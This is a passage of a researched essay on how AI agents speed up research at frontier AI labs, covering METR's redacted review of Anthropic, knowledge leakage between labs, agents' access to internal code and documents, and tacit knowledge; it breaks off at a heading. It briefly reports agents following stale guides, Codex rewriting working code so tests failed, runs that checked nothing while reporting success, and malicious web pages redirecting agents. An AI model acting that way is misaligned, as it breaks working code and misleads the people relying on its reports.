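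METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45, so doubling labour alone multiplies progress by about 1.46, while doubling both doubles it. The dispute matters less for the stock of know-how than for forecasts, because on either account Anthropic is running more experiments and keeping most of the results private.

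The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. Mowshowitz reports that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further.

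These redactions are good evidence that Anthropic believes it has information that would help its rivals, but they reveal little about how much it would help. A missing passage might contain a training method, or only an overall figure, such as the share of computation that goes to reinforcement learning, from which a rival could guess where to look. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

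In one case, outsiders can compare a public statement with the private text behind it. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July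 models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, repeating that the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

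Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety. He wrote that reasons for not publishing something do not justify refusing to share it in confidence with a parliamentary committee, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, because rivals would gain nothing from a document that a few members of parliament read in private. Each additional reader does, however, add some risk of a leak.

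Anthropic did disclose some technical information on the day of White's letter, when it published Kaplan's article with a chart of its pretraining loss and the upper limit on the computation behind most of its models. McCandlish said that disclosing the limit hurt the company competitively, but he thought it was worth doing. Anthropic presumably considers at least some of what METR saw more valuable to a rival than the chart or the limit.

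### How know-how gets out

Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs, and many of those leaving Google DeepMind have gone to Anthropic. Departing researchers can tell a new employer which approach worked, which ones wasted six months, and which result nobody believed at first, but they can't lawfully bring the training code or several years of logs. An in-house agent can read the code and logs but has no access to what researchers remember. The know-how an agent can use most easily may therefore be the slowest to spread between companies.

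Papers spread methods more widely and more slowly. DeepMind embargoes some papers for six months, which is longer than open-weight models lag behind the frontier on average. By the time such a paper appears, a competitor may have found the method itself, and the paper will mainly help people outside the competing developers.

Developers also reveal information by releasing a model, even when they explain very little about it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is the best-known example. When OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it published charts in which scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training recipe, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Withholding the full reasoning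 made the model harder to imitate by distillation, but any other developer could see from the charts that the approach worked and that more computation would improve the results.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview of o1 and 46 days after the full version. In an Epoch AI newsletter that month, Ege Erdil found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek released the weights and a paper explaining the method. It had trained its existing base model on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. For each problem, it sampled a group of attempts and made the model more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. The paper also described two ideas that had failed, which other developers could then skip. One was training a second model to judge each step of the reasoning, and the other was searching through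 possible steps as game-playing programs do.

How DeepSeek did this is disputed. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Mark Chen, then a senior vice president of research at OpenAI, also said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, and both statements could be true. The 130 days are counted from the first public release, which came after the discovery. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, so OpenAI had its method for at least six months before R1 appeared, and probably much longer.

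Copying the idea of reasoning models may have been quicker than getting the full gain from it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025. The usual explanation for Anthropic's change is that coding agents had begun to help its researchers. Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was instead getting the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier.

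Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published its method. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic already had the basic idea but needed the rest of 2025 to acquire what no paper supplied, such as enough suitable tasks, scoring that the model could not cheat, and software that kept thousands of chips busy. The data are sparse, and the trend in an index can change for other reasons. But METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. Such a lead would have lasted about a year, three times as long as Epoch AI's average. At the sixfold rate, a year's lead is equivalent to having six times the computation.

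A developer with a short lead can also hold many private improvements, because it keeps finding new ones while the old ones leak. If it finds them at a steady rate, the number it holds at any moment is that rate multiplied by the average time each stays private. A company that finds ten improvements a month and keeps each private for four months has about forty that its rivals lack. If agents help it find twenty a month and the leaks are no faster, it has about eighty.

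A record of failed experiments keeps its value even after a rival reproduces the successful method, because the rival still doesn't know everything the inventor tried first. DeepSeek had to discover its two dead ends for itself, whether or not OpenAI had already tried them. The record stays useful for as long as people are still tempted to try the same things.

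## How does an agent inside a lab get at internal knowledge?

A record of failed experiments saves an agent time only if the agent finds the right entry before it repeats the failure. This is hard in a large company because the agent's context holds only a tiny part of the company's code and documents.

Only a tiny fraction of a large codebase fits in an agent's context, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer has 50 million lines of code, averaging 10 tokens each, or 500 million tokens in total. A context of one million tokens, the size of Reflection's, holds 0.2 per cent of that, with no room left for the task. An agent that read all the code in batches would fill its context 500 times and, at $2 per million tokens, spend $1,000 on every question. Real codebases can be far bigger. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) puts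 Google's at billions of lines.

The agent has to find the small part of the lab's internal knowledge that matters. It can search code, documents and messages, look up lessons saved from earlier sessions, or query live systems such as run logs. All of these put text into its context. The company can also train the agent's model further on internal material, which puts some of the knowledge into the weights.

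### Searching the code

Code is a more reliable guide to what the software does today than any description of it. In the invented training run where the strength of a penalty had defaulted to zero, an agent could learn how the penalty works by searching the code for the penalty's name. If the search returned 40 lines and the agent opened three of the files, each 500 lines long, it would have read about 15,000 tokens, or 1.5 per cent of its context, and would know the formula and the intended strength.

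Searching works badly when the agent doesn't know which name to look for, or when the fault is a missing line. In the invented run, one part of the software never passed the setting on. A search for the setting's name returns only the places where it occurs, so the agent would have to notice for itself that the name is missing from that part.

Code also leaves out conventions that engineers know but haven't written down. Meta (2026) reports on its engineering blog that agents working on a data-processing pipeline of more than 4,100 files often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong. Two configuration modes used different field names for the same operation, and swapping the names produced wrong output without any error. Dozens of values marked "deprecated" had to stay because removing them would break compatibility.

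Meta then had more than 50 specialised agents read every file, answer five questions about each module, and write 59 short guides. In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40 per cent fewer tool calls (actions such as running a search or opening a file). Each guide takes about 1,000 tokens, so all 59 would fill 6 per cent of a million-token context. (Meta's own figure for the whole set, under 0.1 per cent, looks like a slip, since that is about right for one guide.)

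The agents got the knowledge in the guides by reading the files, including the comments in the code. A patient reader could therefore have found it there already, though Meta says it had previously existed only in engineers' heads.

### Do written guides help?

Many software teams write guides for agents, usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top of the repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The agent's software loads this file into the agent's context at the start of every session. Researchers have tested whether these files help, with mixed results.

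Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular Python repositories and 138 from obscure ones. The agents had no guide, a guide written by a model or, for the obscure repositories only, one written by the project's developers. With model-written guides, success was 0.5 per cent lower on the popular repositories and 2 per cent lower on the obscure ones. With developers' guides, it was 2.4 per cent higher. All three differences could be due to chance, but the 20 to 23 per cent increase in cost with model-written guides was not.

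The agents followed their instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a guide mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a guide, they also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost without solving more tasks. Guides often included an overview of the repository, but this didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, redo 124 small code changes with and without the guide. With it, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They checked 50 of the results to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct. None of the changes exceeded 100 lines, which may partly explain the disagreement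 over cost.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness on three Python repositories, though it could have missed a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. According to a summary in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), however, Shepard and Albrecht revised their guides by testing them on artificial bugs, and agents with the revised guides solved more tasks. A guide tested on agents may therefore be worth having even if the average one isn't.

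Meta objects that the negative results come from well-known projects such as Django, which are already covered in models' pretraining data, so a guide adds nothing. This is a fair objection to the tests on popular repositories, but a weaker one to the 138 tasks from obscure repositories, where model-written guides did no better. Those repositories are also public, though, and mostly in a language that models handle very well. For private code in unusual formats, the only evidence here is Meta's six tasks. I would be surprised if guides were as useless there, but nobody has shown how much they help.

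Guides also go out of date. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker over the guides in 356 public repositories and found references to missing code in 23 per cent of the repositories. Guides inside companies may be no better maintained. Xu and Wu's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 74 per cent of the files that configure AI tools had never changed after being added.

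Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the guide specified one convention and the code consistently used another. Agents followed the outdated guide in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the guide. Codex rewrote working code to match the guide in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

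Xu and Wu suggest this happens because developers train models to rank instructions above text that arrives through tools, so that a malicious web page cannot redirect an agent. The guide reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. When Xu and Wu added a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code in a conflict, agents did so in 91.4 per cent of choices. But they tested only projects where the guide was wrong. In the invented training run the code was wrong, and the same sentence might have led an agent to preserve the bug.

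Outdated commands and file locations do damage that is harder to see. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three real outdated lines and recorded 732 runs in which agents fixed bugs with the line left alone, corrected or deleted. The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions. But with an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra tool calls, and in 19 of 40 runs its first check of the fix ran no tests, even though the computer reported success. None of the agents corrected the guide, so an agent in the next session would read the same outdated line. The project's full tests usually provide a second check on a bug fix, but a training experiment may not have one.

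### Documents and messages

The reasons behind the code, where anyone recorded them, are mostly in design documents, incident reports and chat. A question rarely uses the same words as the passage that answers it, so retrieval systems often compare meanings. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the agent's question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

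Retrieving internal documents can give an agent knowledge that no public text contains. Meta designs its own chips, called MTIA, and keeps their manuals private. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip. If measurements show that memory access is slowing a kernel down, the system retrieves the documentation on the chip's memory, and the agent uses it to write new versions. The system tries hundreds of versions and times them. Meta reports that the resulting kernels sped up the training of one advertising model on MTIA by over 25 per cent, but it doesn't separate how much came from the manuals and how much from trial and error.

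Kini and colleagues call the results of retrieval "quite mixed", depending on how good the search is and how the software presents what it finds. In the invented training run, a search for the penalty would return the misleading "no effect" entry and could easily miss the colleague's later message, which never mentions the penalty.

Agents may also lack access to the documents altogether. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote an entire product of about a million lines. The agents could see only the repository, not Google Docs or chat, so the team copied decisions from Slack into the repository. At first it put everything in one large guide, which left too little room for the task in the agents' context and quickly became outdated. The team now uses a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents, and a separate agent looks for outdated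 ones and proposes corrections.

By August 2026 many people at OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to Slack, according to a post by the company's president, Greg Brockman, quoted in Willison (2026). Brockman adds that people really dislike being asked for help by a coworker's ChatGPT, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. A new employee who finds nothing in the files can ask coworkers, but they may become less willing to help an agent that does the same.

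### Saved lessons and live systems

When a session ends, the agent loses whatever it learned unless the software saves it. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on the models that rank advertisements. After each experiment, a logger writes the configuration, main measurements and outcome to a database. The agent draws on these past successes and failures before it proposes the next experiment. The database is a close public counterpart to the records a frontier developer could give its agents, although ranking models are not language models. Such logging takes little work, but a wrong entry, like the one about the penalty, would mislead the agent in every later session.

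An agent has to query a running system for information that changes by the hour. REA launches training jobs, shuts down while they run, and resumes when they finish. If a job runs out of memory or its loss explodes, the agent consults a runbook of common failures and may drop the job from its plan. Lopopolo's team let its agents query logs and performance measurements, so an engineer could ask for a service to start in under 800 milliseconds and the agent could check whether it did. Logs are current, but they contain only what someone chose to measure. If the logs don't contain the answer, the agent has to run a new experiment, which uses chips.

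OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that staff find coding agents very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents now seem to give some of the answers that colleagues used to give. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices, though much of that went on tasks other than finding information.

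### OpenAI's data agent

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes in much more detail how one internal system combines these routes. The system is an analytics tool, not a research agent. Employees ask it questions such as how many people used a feature last month, and it finds the data, writes and runs a SQL query, and explains the result. Like a research agent, it has difficulty finding the right source among many similar ones. OpenAI had 70,000 datasets at the time, and one employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differed.

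The agent, which then ran on GPT-5.2, draws on six layers of context:

1. Table usage covers the names and types of columns, which tables feed into which, and past queries, from which the agent can see which tables people usually combine.
2. Human annotations are descriptions by staff who know the data, including its pitfalls.
3. Codex enrichment is information that Codex extracts from the code that produces each table.
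4. Institutional knowledge comes from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, and includes product launches, incidents and internal code names.
5. Memory holds corrections and discoveries from earlier conversations.
6. Runtime context comes from live queries, which the agent makes when it has no information about a table or the information is out of date.

A daily job merges table usage, annotations and Codex's findings into a single description, computes embeddings and stores them. When asked a question, the agent retrieves only the most relevant descriptions.

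The code matters because two tables can have the same columns but different contents. One may count all visitors while the other leaves out those who haven't logged in, and that filter appears in the program that fills the table, not in the column names. Emma Tang, who leads the data platform team, told VentureBeat that Codex reads the code behind important tables every day (*OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*). It records where each table's data come from, who owns it, what level of detail it has, which columns link it to other tables, and which tables resemble it. A research agent could document an unlabelled folder of loss curves in the same way if the code that launched the runs still existed.

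Sometimes the explanation for a change in the data is only in the documents. When a user asked why use of a ChatGPT feature called connectors had dipped in December, the agent answered that a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025 had caused an undercount. An agent with access only to the numbers could have mistaken the undercount for a real decline.

The agent has no special access of its own. It passes on the permissions of the person asking, so it can query only the tables that this person could already query. If permission is missing, it says so or looks for another dataset that the user may see, at the risk of answering a slightly different question. The retrieval service applies access rules to documents too. (Developers also limit what agents can reach for security reasons.)

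OpenAI tests the agent on questions for which a person has written a correct query, called the "golden" SQL. Software runs the agent's query and compares both the SQL and the resulting data with the golden version. A grader then scores the answer and explains the score. Exact matching would be too strict, because two different queries can both be right and an extra column may be harmless. The tests run continuously during development, so the team can see when a change makes the agent worse. They work because a question such as how many users there are has a right answer that someone can prepare in advance, which is often not true of a question such as "Why did the loss jump?"

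Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of memory with two screenshots of the same question, about daily logged-in users of ChatGPT's image generator. The agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without memory, but worked for only 1 minute and 22 seconds with it, because memory helped it find the correct tables. That is more than 16 times as fast, but OpenAI picked this one example, and the post gives no average over many questions. It also doesn't show whether the faster answer was right.

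Giving the agent more tools and guidance did not always help. The team first gave it the full set of tools, but it confused those with overlapping functions, so the team cut the number. Very detailed instructions made the results worse because questions that looked alike needed different steps.

### Training on internal material

A company can also train a model on its own code and records, so that the model can follow the house style and recognize the names of internal systems before it searches for anything. Kini and colleagues describe Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that Google trained on about a trillion tokens of internal data, including code, documentation, production logs and discussions between engineers.

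Much of the data records work in progress. One kind of training example pairs a piece of code and a reviewer's comment with the revision that satisfied the reviewer. Another comes from the code editor, which saves snapshots as engineers type. If the software fails to build at snapshot 2 and builds at snapshot 5, the difference between the two contains the repair. Timelines show what an engineer searched for and which documents they opened. Such records are probably as close as training data can come to tacit knowledge, because a model can learn from a repair even if the engineer never explained it.

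The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new material. Google first took a fully pretrained Gemini model and continued training it on internal data. The result was good at internal work and much worse at other things. Google then started from an earlier checkpoint, before the end of pretraining, and mixed some of Gemini's original training data with the internal data. This recovered most of the loss:

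| Percentage of problems solved at the first attempt | Data science | Code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Internal training after pretraining | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Internal training from an earlier checkpoint | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The final customised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 16 per cent lower than the ordinary one on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects. That loss might matter more for a research agent than for a coding assistant.

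Google also had to change how its model routed tokens to experts. Internal data are so uniform that the model sent too many tokens to the same few experts and dropped some of the tokens, as Microsoft's model could when its experts were full. The team had also added examples of step-by-step reasoning to improve the model, but these damaged its ability to call tools.

In September 2025 Google compared the two versions in a blind trial with 29,000 developers over seven working days. Those with the customised model needed 23 per cent fewer rounds of conversation, and 17 per cent more of the code they accepted survived into the final submission. The trial shows that internal training helped with everyday programming at Google, but Kini and colleagues did not compare training with retrieval. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) compared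 them on two large private repositories and found that training worked better when both methods used identical information. But the task was completing code, where the model needs the local style at every line. For a single fact, such as the learning rate of last month's run, search is the more natural tool.

Training is also a slow way to give a model new knowledge. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose own coding model, with 92 billion weights, serves more than 100,000 developers. Full post-training runs need so much computation that the company does them on a fixed schedule. Between runs, its researchers can only try out new data on a small scale, so the model's weights lack anything the company has learned since the last full run. Training on restricted documents also makes permissions harder to enforce. OpenAI's data agent can refuse to open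 a table for a particular user, but a model that has learned a secret from a restricted document might repeat it to anyone.

Companies have said much less about training research agents in this way. Google built its customised Gemini for general software engineering, and Kini and colleagues do not describe using it for AI research. Meta comes closer by training small models on the records of KernelEvolve's sessions and rewarding them for faster kernels. It also plans to fine-tune specialised models to propose experiments for REA.

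OpenAI has said that it kept its own code out of the training data for at least one model. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the company used its internal codebase to test how well GPT-4.5 predicted text, which works only if the model hasn't been trained on that code. OpenAI could still have trained a separate version on the code afterwards for internal use, though its September account of its research agents doesn't mention any such training. A developer whose model had learned its training code would have good reason never to release that model, so outsiders could not find out by testing the public ones.

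## What stays out of an in-house agent's reach?

Search, retrieval and further training can give an agent only what somebody has recorded and the company lets it see. Researchers know a good deal that they have never written down, and companies keep some of their records from most of their own staff, let alone from software. An agent could learn part of what is missing by running experiments, but it would need access for that too.

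### Polanyi on what people cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills such as cycling. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small movements, but she can't say what they are and may be entirely wrong about them. She relies on these movements while attending to the ride, and she rides worse if she attends to the movements instead.

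Polanyi thought recognition works the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until he learns to apply it to patients. A teacher can give him instructions and examples, but he still has to discover for himself whatever the teacher could not put into words. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some parts of a skill, but never all of them.

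A researcher who glances at a loss curve and says the run is in trouble may be like Polanyi's doctor, unable to list the features she is reacting to. But a network could learn to recognise trouble without that list if it were trained on thousands of curves, each labelled with what happened next, and its developers might not be able to list the features either. Polanyi's argument is a much bigger problem for software that follows rules written by people. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that such AI would fail because rules cannot capture skilled know-how, and language models have reopened the question.

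Recent papers disagree about whether AI systems can acquire tacit knowledge. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which is about social science, holds that they "have no access to the tacit dimension". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) holds that models do pick up tacit knowledge in pretraining, though gaps in that knowledge will hold them back on frontier tasks. The second view is more plausible, because skilled people's writing contains traces of skills they never describe. How much a model can learn this way depends on what gets into the writing.

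### Collins and the TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which written accounts were not enough. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at five North American laboratories.

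Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

Some authors left things out on purpose, but even people who wanted to help could not tell visitors everything, because they did not know which details mattered. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (opposition to changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Someone who had seen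 a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Written instructions could also be too strict. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

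Much of this difficulty disappears when the apparatus is software. A training program needs a value for every setting, including those nobody has thought about, whereas a circuit diagram can omit the length of a lead. For example, the repeated random seed that spoiled Hugging Face's SmolLM3 run was in the code all along. An agent with the code, the data and the same kind of chips can therefore repeat an experiment without understanding it, just as a laboratory that failed to build a TEA laser could buy one.

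The agent would still have to work out which details matter, because the code contains thousands of them and doesn't mark the crucial one. If a recipe stops working on a larger model, the agent has to decide which settings to suspect. It may also go to great trouble to preserve something as unimportant as the exact shape of those electrodes. It could test the settings by varying them one at a time, which takes little compute on a small model but an enormous amount on a large one.

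### Nuclear weapons designers

Nuclear weapons designers are a closer comparison because they had detailed software as well as documents. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a study for which MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The programs that simulated an explosion had between 100,000 and a million lines, but the designers said the programs still left out "major pieces of physics". They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it.

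Experienced designers therefore relied on judgement about which parts of a program to trust. They passed it on by working alongside younger colleagues, who needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic."

Developers of frontier models have to judge how far to trust extrapolations from small runs. An agent can read the fitted curve in a file, but the curve does not show where it will stop being accurate.

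Developers do have far better data than the weapons designers had. A nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments, and most measurements are totals for the whole event. A training run records its loss at every step, and engineers can stop it, copy it and resume it from an earlier checkpoint. An agent could learn some of the judgement of experienced people by comparing what they did at each point with what happened next.

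The history of the atomic bomb also shows how hard it is to measure what documents leave out. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But they also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the skills missing from the documents account for only part of the four years.

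MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that some of their evidence came from people who were resisting a nuclear test ban and whose occupation was under threat. AI researchers have a similar reason to believe that their judgement can't be automated, while their employers, who sell automation, have a reason to believe that it can.

The designers' judgement was also partly collective. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues for review, and no design went into production without intensive criticism. According to Taber's review of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge is located in society and not in any one person. In an AI company, this might include a shared sense of which questions are settled and whose results to trust. An agent that reads the company's chat can pick up some of it, but not what people say in untranscribed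 meetings.

### Can agents learn by practice?

If people acquire judgement by running experiments, agents might too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models' judgement about experiments separately from their coding. Each model tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. The eight tasks included selecting pretraining data and training language models. Jaffe and Sherburn invented the tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen a solution.

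They recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. Each attempt could use 40 hours of chip time, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The main measure was

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach it

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so models have recently improved mostly in how quickly they reach a good result.

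Any tacit knowledge the experts had did not let them beat the best model on these tasks, which is strong evidence against the view that AI has no access to such knowledge. The result is weaker evidence that agents learn from practice, because the test does not separate the judgement a model already had from what it learned during the attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that gave quick feedback and were easy to check. Because they chose the problems themselves, they did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

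Agents did worse when they had more to decide. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents with large budgets tried to produce papers fit for a leading machine-learning conference. They managed the chips and fixed their own bugs, and experts found their first hypotheses interesting. But when an experiment refuted a hypothesis, the agents struggled to find a new approach. They also lacked judgement about when to act on criticism and which parts of a question would make a compelling paper. Some failures occurred because the agents could not use their instructions effectively after the software had condensed their context to save space. Newer models may do better than those in the case studies.

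OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale them up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, and the agents still needed help with many of the longer tasks. The agents may lack the judgement to make such decisions, or OpenAI may prefer to leave them to people.

Practice also takes a lot of computation. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which drew on discussions with five researchers from leading AI companies about automating their work, concluded that a shortage of computation for experiments would probably hold back progress. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run used about 7 million chip-hours, enough for about 176,000 attempts at a TasteVal task. An agent can practise on small problems as often as the company allows, but neither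 people nor agents get many attempts at the largest runs. An agent does have the advantage that it could read the logs of all the large runs, while an engineer remembers the few she worked on.

### What the records get wrong

Some of those logs and the documents around them are out of date. Xu and Wu found that agents tend to follow an outdated guide even when the code contradicts it.

Many records also lack the reasons for a decision, sometimes because nobody knew them. One of the TEA laser's developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A training recipe can likewise contain a setting that worked once and that nobody has dared to change since. An agent can copy the value but can't tell when it will stop being right. If someone asks for the reason, the agent may offer a plausible guess, and if it saves the guess, later agents may take it for a fact.

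Teams are less likely to write up failures than successes. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas and ten of them work. It writes up nine of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures. An agent that searches the write-ups finds 27 ideas, a third of which worked, although the true rate was one in ten. It will greatly overestimate the next idea's chance of working, and it will have no record of the other 72 failures to keep it from repeating them.

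The raw logs would cover all 100 ideas if somebody had noted what each run was testing. Even then, a disappointing loss curve looks much the same whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug, as with the penalty in the invented training run. The logs also don't include ideas that a senior researcher talked everyone out of trying.

Agents are also changing what gets recorded. OpenAI reports that posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help, and to its knowledge they have not moved to another channel run by people. Others can later find an answer posted in a shared channel, but an agent's transcript, though it may be more complete, helps the next person only if the company keeps it and makes it searchable. Junior researchers who ask an agent instead of a colleague may also miss some of the kind of apprenticeship through which weapons designers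 learned their judgement.

### Compartments inside a company

Companies also keep good, complete records away from people who could use them. Under compartmentalisation, employees see only the information they need for their own project, so that a spy or a careless colleague can leak only part of what the company knows.

OpenAI adopted strict controls on internal access, according to a Financial Times report of 8 July 2025 based on several unnamed people close to the company (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025)). The company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped this up after DeepSeek released R1 (OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*). Employees needed specific clearance for each project, a system called "information tenting", and internal systems stayed offline unless someone approved a connection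 (The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*).

While OpenAI was developing o1, only staff with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing," and adds that OpenAI has since refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. All these articles draw on the same anonymous sources, and they describe rules for employees, not for agents. But OpenAI's data agent works with the permissions of the person using it, and a research agent that did the same would face the same barriers as its user.

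Such barriers can hide records that an agent needs. In the invented training run, a colleague found that a setting never reached part of the code. If her project had been restricted, her note about the fault would have been restricted too, and an agent on another project could spend days on the same fault. The agent's human colleagues might still hear about it in conversation, unless the rules forbid that too.

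### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

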